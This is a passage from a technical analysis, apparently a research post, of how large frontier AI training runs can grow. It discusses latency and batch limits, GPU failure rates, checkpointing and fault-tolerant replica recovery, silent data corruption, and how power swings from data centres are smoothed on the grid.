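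A longer run also raises the limit, since the formula squares t. Epoch AI reports that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Extending a run from three months to nine would raise the efficient limit ninefold, to nearly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, and require only three times as many chips.

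### The limits in numbers of chips

Over 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would take about 6.5 million H100s or 2.6 million GB200s. A run at the latency wall would take about 2.6 billion GB200s. Runs would become unaffordable long before that, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOPs would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

The hypothetical run uses about a ninth of the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit, so the model does not rule out runs on hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The largest known run, which Epoch AI identifies as Grok 4, is smaller still, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the limit in late 2027, though Kaplan's figures for Claude make such steady growth less certain.

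Suitable sites could exist soon afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. If that growth continues, one site would have the equivalent of 6.5 million H100s in early 2028.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their formula to be right only to within one or two orders of magnitude, so a ninefold margin is within its expected error.

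### Testing the hardware assumptions

The bandwidth estimate uses the H100's listed network speed of 50 GB per second, but Meta measured 40 to 45 GB per second. Because the limit depends on the fourth power of this speed, using Meta's figures would reduce the limit to between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. That is still at least three times the size of the hypothetical run.

Newer hardware makes a bigger difference in the other direction. Suppose we treat a rack of 72 GB200s as a single chip, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did with an eight-GPU server. The rack does more than nine times as much arithmetic as the server, but its GPUs exchange most of their data over fast links, and τ falls to about 8 microseconds. Latency then becomes the limit, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. This is probably too high, because the full simulation gave only 4 × 10²⁹ even when fast links connected every H100 in the cluster.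 But it suggests that the hypothetical run is much further below the limit on GB200 racks than the factor of nine implies.

The latency estimate is optimistic because it assumes that combining results takes no longer when more GPUs take part. In common networks, the delay grows with the number of servers. In a broader report on how far training can grow by 2030, Epoch AI estimates a delay of about 50 microseconds per multiplication when 16 servers combine their results. Using that figure in the formula for the latency wall would lower the maximum from 2 × 10³¹ to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, which is still some 300 times the size of the hypothetical run. Epoch AI gives a higher range for the wall, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOPs, because it assumes larger batches and runs of up to nine months.

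### Testing the batch rule

The batch rule is an extrapolation. It relates the useful batch size to the loss, whereas the later measurements described above relate it to the amount of training data. For the hypothetical run's 88 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' rule allows a batch of about 82 million tokens in exchange for 20 per cent more data, so the model's batch of 19 million tokens looks cautious.

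If Merrill and colleagues' plateau of 17 million tokens held for models of any size, the batch at the limit would shrink from 27 million tokens to 17 million, and the limit would fall to roughly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. That is still more than three times the compute of the hypothetical run.

A shortage of text is a more serious challenge. In the model, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs uses 260 trillion tokens, all of them new. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, and notes that filtering for the FineWeb dataset removed about 85 per cent of tokens. Similar filtering of the indexed web would leave about 75 trillion words. A developer without enough images, video or synthetic text would have to train on the same data several times.

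*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows that repetition favours smaller batches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens, reached its lowest loss with batches of about 262,000 tokens. Two rules for setting batch size on fresh data give batches about three and five times as large. The random noise in small batches probably keeps the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. With enough time, a small batch on 16 GPUs gave a lower loss than a larger batch on 64.

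Min then extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. Training to near the lowest loss would take 214 passes over the data and 340 million steps. This would last 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Using eight times as many GPUs to divide the model further would make each step 3.75 times as fast, but adding GPUs beyond that would not help. The run would still take about six years, even though its total compute of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs is well below that of the hypothetical run.

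This is the strongest reason to think the limit could be lower than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, but it is weak evidence about frontier runs. Min's largest experiment used 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens, the step times come from a simulation, and Min calls the example illustrative. A developer with a deadline could also accept a somewhat higher loss by stopping much earlier or using a larger batch.

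### What the idealised cluster leaves out

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every chip works on the same step. Letting replicas exchange updates less often would relax both limits, but the evidence comes from much smaller runs. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published run using DiLoCo, one such method, trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 1/40,000 of 2 × 10²⁸.

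Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, applied the model to the GTX 580, a graphics card that researchers used for a famous image-recognition network in 2012. They found that about 16 million of these cards could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs in three months at good utilisation, using 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism.

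The model assumes steady step times and no stragglers, which no real cluster could achieve. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that step times become unstable as clusters grow, partly because of how communication software, the network and the placement of GPUs interact. The model also assumes there is enough electricity, although Epoch AI expects power, followed by the supply of chips, to limit training before latency does.

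Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think failures on a million or more GPUs would be hard but probably manageable. At the interruption rate Meta reported for Muse Wonder, a run on 2.6 million GB200s would be interrupted about once a minute. If every interruption stopped the whole run for several minutes, the run would make almost no progress, however fast its memory and network were.

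## Failures, recovery and the time they cost

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed accelerator stops the whole job, so larger jobs stop more often. If each accelerator fails at random, once in M hours on average, a job on N accelerators has N times as many failures per hour as a single chip, and

average time between interruptions = M ÷ N

Doubling the number of accelerators therefore halves the interval. *SPARe* notes that *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* confirmed this rule for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. Because M is measured in accelerator-hours, it can be used to compare jobs of different sizes.

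### Published failure rates

Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training on 16,384 GPUs. That is 21.2 million GPU-hours in total, or one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, approximately. Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is one per 83,000 GPU-hours with eight GPUs in each server.

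*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the failure rates Meta uses to plan clusters of 72-GPU racks. A tray of two GPUs fails once in 20,000 hours, and a fault that affects the whole rack occurs once in 10,000 hours. A rack has 36 trays, so it fails 36 ÷ 20,000 + 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0019 times an hour, or about once per 38,000 GPU-hours.

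| Job or estimate | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval on 294,912 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 51,000 | 10 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 17 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 6 minutes |
| Meta's planning figures for 72-GPU racks | 38,000 | 8 minutes |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 10 minutes |
| Prometheus, after further fixes | 54,000 | 11 minutes |

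Part of the spread comes from differences in hardware and in what each team counts as an interruption, but the age of the cluster matters more. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus cluster at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, or one per 192 GPU-hours. Over the next year, Meta cut this rate by 99 per cent, to about 11 a day.

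Eleven interruptions a day is still one per 17,500 GPU-hours, a much higher rate than the one per 47,000 that Lee and colleagues report for the Muse Wonder runs. The two figures probably cover different jobs or periods. Meta's target is two a day, or about one per 100,000 GPU-hours.

The gap between 30,000 and 83,000 is harder to explain, because both figures come from Salpekar and colleagues. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes, but they report a failure every 18. They say the 18-minute figure comes from production data but do not explain the difference. Perhaps the larger cluster was newer, or its size exposed faults that smaller jobs had not. In that case M is not constant, and the time between failures in a first run on 294,912 GPUs should probably be nearer 6 minutes than 17. Prometheus is otherwise the best guide, since it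 uses GB200-class chips and a frontier model was trained on them.

### What fails

Salpekar and colleagues sorted 678 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job by cause. At the published rate, that many interruptions would take about ten weeks.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the communication software | 61 | 9.0% |
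| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Machine maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

High-bandwidth memory tops the list mainly because GPU faults have become rarer. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, GPU faults caused 148 interruptions and memory faults caused 72. That is one GPU fault per 143,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 1.1 million in the later job. The frequency of memory faults fell much less, from one per 295,000 GPU-hours to one per 365,000. The two reports may classify faults differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall in GPU faults. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall to fixes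 for particular faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

Some failures share a single cause, such as a firmware bug that put a growing number of drives into a read-only state. A team can fix such a bug once for the whole fleet, but until then the formula's assumption that failures are independent does not hold. Protocols such as MRC can absorb many network faults, but network faults are only about a twentieth of all failures.

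### How often to save a checkpoint

After a full restart, the job has to repeat every step since its last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss but spends more time on saving. Let C be the time that training pauses for each checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints and T the time between failures. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so

share of time lost = C ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2T)

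The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero, which gives

best interval between checkpoints: τ = √(2 × C × T)

smallest share lost = √(2 × C ÷ T)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. It is accurate only when C is much shorter than T. The table compares a 60-second pause, which *SPARe* assumes for a very large model, with the 50-millisecond pause in Meta's planning figures.

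| Time between failures | Best interval, 60-second pause | Time lost | Best interval, 50-millisecond pause | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3) | 19 minutes | 10% | 33 seconds | 0.3% |
| 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% | 10 seconds | 1% |
| 11 minutes | 5 minutes | 43% | 8 seconds | 1% |

A pause of 50 milliseconds is plausible if the chips only copy their state to nearby memory and other software writes it to storage while training continues. Writing to storage takes longer than the pause, which is probably why Quirk and colleagues assume a checkpoint every 250 seconds instead of every few seconds.

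In their planning figures, failures also now waste much more time on restarts than on work lost since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 250 seconds, a failure destroys about 125 seconds of work on average. Detecting the failure takes another 60 seconds and restarting the job takes 6 minutes, together more than three times as long as the lost work.

### Why restarts dominate at 100,000 GPUs

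Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart at several job sizes, but only once per size. If the job returns all its GPUs to the scheduler and asks for a new set, allocation can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of that delay. The time to load the software and the checkpoint hardly increases with job size.

The time to connect the GPUs grows from 17 seconds with about 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds with 98,304. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the data. In total, a restart takes up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, for training.

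This calculation assumes evenly spaced failures. If they come at random, a given minute is productive only when no failure occurred in the 10 minutes before it. The probability of that is e^(−10/18), so goodput would be 57 per cent. If chips fail only while they are training, the job gets 18 minutes of work for every 10-minute restart, so goodput would be 64 per cent. These figures all assume that the job loses no completed steps, so better checkpoints could not raise them.

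On 294,912 GPUs, connection time would reach 10 minutes even if it grew only in proportion to the number of GPUs. Meta's faster start-up software might shorten this, but the other stages would remain. If the whole restart still took 10 minutes and failures came exactly every 6 minutes, the run would make no progress. Random failures at the same average rate would leave some gaps long enough for training, but goodput would be at most 19 per cent.

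### Restarting one replica at a time

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most full restarts by stopping only the replica that contains the failed GPU. The other replicas continue training with a slightly smaller batch during repairs. Replicas exchange only gradients, so the all-reduce between them is the only communication that has to work when some replicas are missing.

Standard communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start and leaves control to the GPUs, which are badly suited to complicated decisions. In Meta's version, the CPU manages the connections while the GPU moves and adds the data. If a GPU in the ring stops responding for 60 seconds, the CPUs close the old connections and form a new ring from the remaining GPUs. Meta's version exchanged gradients at about the same speed as the standard software.

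A failure can interrupt an exchange after some GPUs have received the full sum but before others have. One GPU in each replica checks whether all the others in that replica have finished. If so, the replica updates its parameters and moves on. If not, its GPUs discard their gradients and repeat the step. Because each replica runs this check separately, one may end up a step behind another. The replica that is behind then rejoins the way a repaired replica does.

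To rejoin, the repaired replica must load its parameters while the others keep training. By the time it has loaded the state from the end of step 99, the others have nearly finished step 100. In Meta's solution, the repaired replica joins the gradient exchange for step 100 and contributes zeros. It receives the same sum as the others and applies the same update to the same starting parameters, so every replica begins step 101 in the same state.

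The repaired replica copies its state from healthy replicas through the servers' CPU memory, usually in less than one step. The run needs a saved checkpoint only if the whole job goes down, so it writes a full one to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a job that had to restart from the last checkpoint each time would rarely reach the next checkpoint.

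Salpekar and colleagues also require the run to use each batch of data exactly once. A repaired replica resumes its share of the data where it left off. If one replica fails much more often than the rest, it may still have data left when the others finish, but this has rarely been a problem.

Other companies use related methods. According to Salpekar and colleagues, ByteDance still restarts the whole job from a checkpoint but keeps standby machines ready. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes training that continues automatically with fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure, but gives no further details. Researchers have also built systems that reroute work around a broken GPU by rebuilding the pipelines. Salpekar and colleagues doubt that these systems would work well across buildings, where latency is high and bandwidth is limited.

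### The recovery test on 98,304 GPUs

In Meta's test, engineers deliberately stopped one of the 12 replicas. The other 11 took about three minutes to detect the failure, form a new ring and repeat the interrupted step, while Meta had expected about a minute and a half. Software that smooths changes in power demand added 45 seconds, and a bug that rebuilt the ring unnecessarily added another 45. The 11 replicas then trained at their normal speed per GPU.

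The repaired replica's return caused another delay of about 100 seconds. Its first step was slow, and the healthy replicas waited a limited time for it so that it could contribute sooner. All 12 replicas then ran at full speed.

The effect on goodput follows from the length of the stall and the number of replicas:

goodput = (T − s − (R − s) ÷ n) ÷ T

Here T is the time between failures, s is how long the whole run stalls, R is the total time to repair a replica and n is the number of replicas. For the rest of the repair, R − s, the run loses only one replica's share of its output.

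With T = 18 minutes, s = 3, R = 10 and n = 12, the formula gives 80 per cent, the figure that Salpekar and colleagues report. The calculation in their paper multiplies by 11/18 instead of 11/12, and as printed it gives only 68 per cent.

The three-minute stall is a more serious reason for caution about the 80 per cent figure. It roughly adds the expected minute and a half at the failure to the 100 seconds at the return. The stalls in the test itself added up to about 4.7 minutes, which gives 72 per cent. The 80 per cent is a reasonable forecast rather than a measurement, because it assumes that Meta's later fixes for the two extra delays work.

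### Whether missing replicas harm the model

A missing replica makes the batch smaller and the gradient noisier. To see whether this harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues used 256 H100s to train mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. They began removing replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest tests, they removed three at once for 4,000 steps and did this twice in every 11,000 steps, so replicas were missing almost three quarters of the time.

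For the same number of tokens, training loss and results on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text did not clearly differ from those of an uninterrupted run. The loss fluctuated more while replicas were missing but later returned to normal. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4 per cent.

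These models were hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, and rare instabilities might appear only in much larger ones. But the interruptions were far longer than a 10-minute repair, which lasts only 30 steps at 20 seconds each. The evidence is good enough that the main worry about this method is reliability rather than model quality.

### Goodput with 36 replicas

The next table applies the formula to the hypothetical run, with 36 replicas and 10-minute repairs. The 4.7-minute column uses the stalls from Meta's test, and the 3-minute column uses Meta's forecast after the two fixes. Achieving the results in the last column would also require repaired replicas to return without delaying the others.

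| Time between failures | Whole job restarts | 4.7-minute stall | 3-minute stall | 1.5-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0% | 20% | 47% | 71% |
| 11 minutes | 9% | 56% | 71% | 84% |
| 17 minutes | 41% | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| 20 minutes (Meta's target) | 50% | 76% | 84% | 91% |

Fault-tolerant replicas make an otherwise hopeless run possible, but not necessarily efficient. Going from 12 replicas to 36 cuts the output lost during each repair from a twelfth to a thirty-sixth, but each failure still stalls all 294,912 GPUs for just as long.

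Shortening the stall therefore raises goodput much more than shortening repairs does. With a failure every 6 minutes and a 3-minute stall, halving the repair time raises goodput only from 47 to 49 per cent, whereas halving the stall raises it to 71 per cent. Cutting the total stall to 30 seconds would raise it to 87 per cent.

Shorter stalls look achievable. The 60-second timeout is three times the length of Meta's steps, and GB200s would finish a step of the same size in about 8 seconds, so a timeout of 25 seconds might be enough. Meta also plans to replace the timeout with a diagnostic tool that can find a broken server within seconds.

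The table's estimates are somewhat pessimistic at short intervals because they assume evenly spaced failures. If failures come at random, some occur during a stall already under way, and the 47 per cent figure rises to about 59. However, the formula also assumes that every recovery succeeds. A single fault that disables the ring itself, or several buildings at once, would still force a full restart.

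### Replacing the missing work

Meta's method continues with a smaller batch after a failure, whereas *SPARe* proposes to keep the batch whole by having the surviving replicas do the missing work. Each replica receives a list of r portions of the batch, and each portion appears on the lists of r different replicas. At first, every replica computes only the first portion on its list. After a failure, the survivors also compute the next portion, and a controller reorders the lists so that the survivors cover the whole batch in as few rounds as possible.

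With N replicas, the job can survive on average about

Γ(1/r) ÷ r × N^(1 − 1/r)

failures before some portion has no surviving copy and everything must restart. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 600 replicas and 20 portions on each list, the job survives about 426 failures. Ordinary replication with the same protection would need 20 times the computation, whereas *SPARe* needs 2.8 times on average.

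The paper's simulation covers 600,000 H100s training a model with 10 trillion parameters. A GPU fails every 5 minutes, and a full restart takes an hour. The table gives training time as a multiple of the time without failures.

| Replicas | Ordinary replication | *SPARe* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 600 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Jobs that relied on checkpoints alone completed at most a few steps. *SPARe* improves greatly on full restarts and on replication, but its useful share is still only 34 to 43 per cent. After even one failure, every replica computes two portions instead of one, which roughly doubles step time until the next full restart.

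Meta's method would probably do at least as well as *SPARe*. With 73 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, a failure every 5 minutes and 10-minute repairs, the formula gives Meta's method a goodput of 38 per cent if each stall lasts 3 minutes and 68 per cent if it lasts 1.5 minutes. The comparison is generous to *SPARe*, whose simulation assumes that the survivors can remove a failed replica in a tenth of a second and need no long timeout. The main advantage of *SPARe* is that every update uses the full batch. That would matter if a changing batch size damaged the model, but Meta's accuracy experiments suggest it does not.

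### Spare GPUs

A failed replica needs a replacement GPU before it can return. Without spare GPUs, a large job has to take them from smaller jobs. Notes on *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describe how repeated failures of large jobs push out many small ones.

In Prometheus, 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack work and eight are spares, according to ServerNews. Each rack needs its own spares because a spare in one rack can't use the fast links of another. Meta plans for repairs to take 24 hours, so at the failure rates given earlier only about 0.4 per cent of GPUs are out of service at any time. Without spares in each rack, though, one broken tray would put all 72 GPUs out of use, and Meta would have to hold back 8.6 per cent of its racks as replacements.

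Quirk and colleagues calculate that keeping eight GPUs in each rack as spares gives about 2 per cent more useful output than keeping none. While the spares are idle, the other 64 GPUs can draw more power and run about 3.4 per cent faster. Without that speedup, racks with spares would produce about 1 per cent less than racks without them. The 2 per cent advantage is small enough that different assumptions about failure rates or repair times can reverse it.

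A run that uses 294,912 GPUs, with 64 of the 72 in each rack active, needs 4,608 racks and leaves 36,864 GPUs as spares. At the $4 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, the spares would cost about $320 million over 90 days. Using 64 GPUs per rack does suit a training layout, because 64 divides evenly into groups of 16 or 32 and 72 does not.

The layout can also leave whole racks idle. A replica of 8,192 GPUs fills 128 racks of 64, and Meta's planning figures divide a cluster into zones of 256 racks. Two replicas would fill a zone and leave no spare rack to replace one that fails. If each replica had to stay within one zone, reserving even a few racks would leave room for only one replica, and more than a hundred racks would be idle. Planners can avoid this by making zones slightly larger or replicas slightly smaller.

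Spares shorten the wait for a working GPU, but someone or something still has to find the broken one and restart its replica.

### Finding failed and slow GPUs

When a synchronous job hangs, almost every GPU appears stuck because it is waiting for others. Meta's diagnostic tool first finds the collective communication that is holding up all the others, then the GPUs within it that never joined or joined but made no progress. The tool collects records every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses them in under 5 seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. In tests on jobs of a few hundred GPUs, it identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases.

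Stragglers are harder to notice because the job keeps running. To find them, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in communication. The slow GPU has the lowest total because it joins last, when all the others are already waiting.

Fault-tolerant replicas do not solve this problem by themselves. A GPU that makes every step take 40 seconds instead of 20 stays within the 60-second timeout, so its replica remains in the ring and the whole run continues at half speed. Six minutes at that speed loses as much work as a 3-minute stall. If engineers expect the slowdown to last longer than six minutes, they should remove the replica and replace the GPU. However, ByteDance's records showed that many delays come from uneven work rather than bad hardware, and replacing a GPU would not fix those delays.

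### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running at normal speed but produce wrong numbers without raising an error. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent data corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to only seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

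*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites two other reports from large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's training to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At the rates of Meta's two jobs, a run on 294,912 GPUs would have an interruption of this kind every 5 to 12 hours, and all these figures include only the cases that someone noticed.

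Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an H100 and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then inserted such errors into 7,664 training runs in two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. Training usually survived rare errors, but defects in some circuits, combined with some number formats, made it fail completely even when errors were only moderately frequent.

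The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. A wrong activation affects only one step, whereas a wrong parameter gradient changes the model itself. Flipping one of a number's lowest bits barely changes it, but flipping a bit in the exponent can change it by orders of magnitude. The runs averaged about an hour and a half of computing time each, with one defect at a time, so they provide little evidence about small errors that build up over months.

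Fault-tolerant replicas offer little protection against wrong gradients. The all-reduce adds a wrong gradient to the sum like any other, and every replica applies the result. Their parameters still match, so comparing them would miss the error, although it could catch a chip that received the right sum and then miscalculated its own update. A replica that returns after a repair also copies any damage in the state it loads.

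Meta instead tests suspect servers separately. Engineers switch off the software features that make results vary slightly between runs, train on the same data several times and compare the checkpoints. A healthy server then gives identical results, so any difference points to a fault. The test can only catch a fault that occurs while it is running, and some defects appear only at certain temperatures or voltages.

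If the team discovers damage late, it has to return to a checkpoint from before the damage and loses the progress made since. Losing a day this way would waste as much time as 480 three-minute stalls. The team therefore needs to keep old checkpoints even if the run can recover from a broken GPU without them.

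## Power supply, several buildings and distant sites

A hypothetical run on 294,912 accelerators would need about 533 MW of electricity if it used as much power per GPU as an existing Meta site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, where five buildings with a combined supply of 150 MW hold about 83,000 GB200s. That is 1.8 kW per GPU, including the share used by CPUs, networks, cooling and supporting servers.

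Each of Meta's buildings has about 30 MW of power, so the run would fill 18 of them. A replica of 8,192 GPUs needs about 15 MW, so each building would hold two replicas, and only gradients would have to travel between buildings. These buildings are ordinary air-cooled data centres, and the run would need fewer if they were larger and purpose-built.

### Running the chips below full power

Ardestani and colleagues consider electricity a tighter limit on AI data centres than the supply of chips. When power is the limit, what matters is

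total output = (power supply ÷ power per GPU) × output per GPU

A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W. Meta's simulations predicted that limiting it to 1,000 W would cut training speed by only 5 per cent, because memory-bound work and communication need less power than large matrix products. The table shows Meta's planning figures for 150 MW, with performance relative to the H100.

| | H100, 700 W | GB200, 960 W | GB200, 1,200 W |
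|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that fit | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Performance per GPU | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Total performance | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Meta first set the power limit at 960 W. After measuring the real racks, it raised the limit to 1,020 W, which made training 2 to 3 per cent faster.

By these figures, the hypothetical run would need 514 MW at the lower setting and 598 MW at the higher one. A company with plenty of power and too few chips should choose the higher setting.

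The electricity itself is fairly cheap. A run that draws 533 MW for 90 days uses 1.15 million MWh, which costs about $80 million at an assumed $70 per MWh. That is around 3 per cent of the $2.5 billion estimated earlier for the accelerators.

### One campus, one region or distant sites

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) states that power and grid limits prevent a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of synchronous GPUs. But *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes training campuses of 300 MW to 10 GW, including 2 GW sites already partly in operation. The hypothetical run would fit on one of those 2 GW sites. A company without such a campus may still find two supplies of 270 MW sooner than one of 533 MW.

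The performance penalty for splitting the run depends on distance. The table gives the ranges that Li and colleagues use. "Bandwidth" is the share of its full network speed that each GPU gets when all GPUs send data over these links at once.

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between zones of a building | up to about 5 km | 25–50% | 20–30 µs |
| Between buildings in a region | tens of km to 100 km | 13–33% | 50 µs or more |
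| Between regions | hundreds of km | 13% or less | 100 µs to several ms |

A single campus gives the best network, but it also puts the whole load on one part of the grid.

### Why the load rises and falls

In a synchronous job, the chips calculate together and then wait for data together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that GPUs draw close to their maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80 per cent within milliseconds.

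At 960 W each, the GPUs in the hypothetical run would draw 283 MW, so an 80 per cent drop would remove about 226 MW of demand. The usual swing would be smaller because much of the communication overlaps with calculation, but a failure that stalls every replica could cause the full drop. Demand would return just as suddenly when training resumed.

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, but NVIDIA says power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings in demand are also dangerous because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and small swings at one of these frequencies can build up into large oscillations.

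| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Large areas of the grid joined by long power lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
| 7 to over 100 Hz | The shafts that join turbines to generators |

In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation in power draw lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Faster chips can move a job into this range by shortening its steps. A 20-second step repeats at 0.05 Hz. A step of 74 million tokens would take 294,912 GB200s about 2.7 seconds, so it would repeat at 0.37 Hz. Shorter pauses within each step add higher frequencies.

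Grid operators have already seen such effects. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Dominion recorded a cycle of about 0.40 Hz from data-centre load and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. In January 2019, a malfunctioning power plant in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only when the plant went offline. The oscillations did no serious harm, but their source was only about 200 MW, slightly less than the largest swing estimated for the hypothetical run.

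Utilities may therefore limit how fast a customer's demand can rise or fall, how far it can vary over short periods, and how much of the variation can occur at dangerous frequencies. Splitting a run across several sites makes the swing at each one smaller, but demand at sites on the same grid would still rise and fall together.

### Smoothing the load

Nvidia built a power-smoothing feature into the GB200. The operator sets a GPU's minimum power during training, how long the GPU stays at that minimum after work stops, and how fast its power may rise or fall, in watts per second. If a utility allowed changes of 10 MW per second, for example, the 226 MW drop would have to take at least 23 seconds.

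To stay above the minimum power level, a GPU burns power without doing useful work. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 per cent of the chip's rated power on a real training job and found that it raised energy use by 10.5 per cent. The GB200's minimum can't be set higher than 90 per cent, and its brief peaks reach 110 per cent, so its power can still vary by 20 per cent of the rating. That could still be too much for a strict utility, such as one that lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW.

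Software can fill gaps in GPU activity with artificial work, whatever the type of GPU. Microsoft's version, Firefly, monitors each GPU and starts matrix multiplications when its activity drops. This slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but it kept many CPU cores busy, and a crash in the artificial work could also crash the training job.

Meta's version runs all the time and can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. It uses only numbers already inside the processor, so it does not compete with training for memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than usual, training probably needs the same circuits, so the software backs off. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed training's power swings on a cluster filling a whole region and slowed training by less than 3 per cent.

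Storing energy avoids most of the waste. Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they calculate, which may also reduce the peak supply a site needs. But storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive, and these events are rare. Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the regular swings and GPU smoothing for the long ramps.

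For a run of this size, lost time costs more than wasted energy. Using 10.5 per cent more electricity would add at most about $8 million to the estimate above, while a 3 per cent slowdown would waste about $76 million of accelerator time. The wasted energy is used between peaks in power draw, so it does not require a larger supply.

It is less certain how long the smoothing features built into some Nvidia racks will last. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life of the GB200's feature reasonable for a GPU that lasts about five years. Neither source is neutral, since Oracle was explaining why it had built its own software and Nvidia's engineers were assessing their own product. Both estimates are well above the 90 days of the hypothetical run, but a company will want to use the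 chips for longer than one run.

Power smoothing can also delay recovery from failures. In Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs, it added 45 seconds to the stall after a replica failed. With a failure every 11 minutes, a delay of that length would waste 7 per cent of the run, more than twice the smoother's normal overhead, unless Meta's later fix works at full scale.

### A power limit in one building

A power shortage in one building can slow a synchronous job across every building it uses. If a switchboard gets too close to its limit and the GPUs it supplies have to slow down, every other GPU in the job waits for them.

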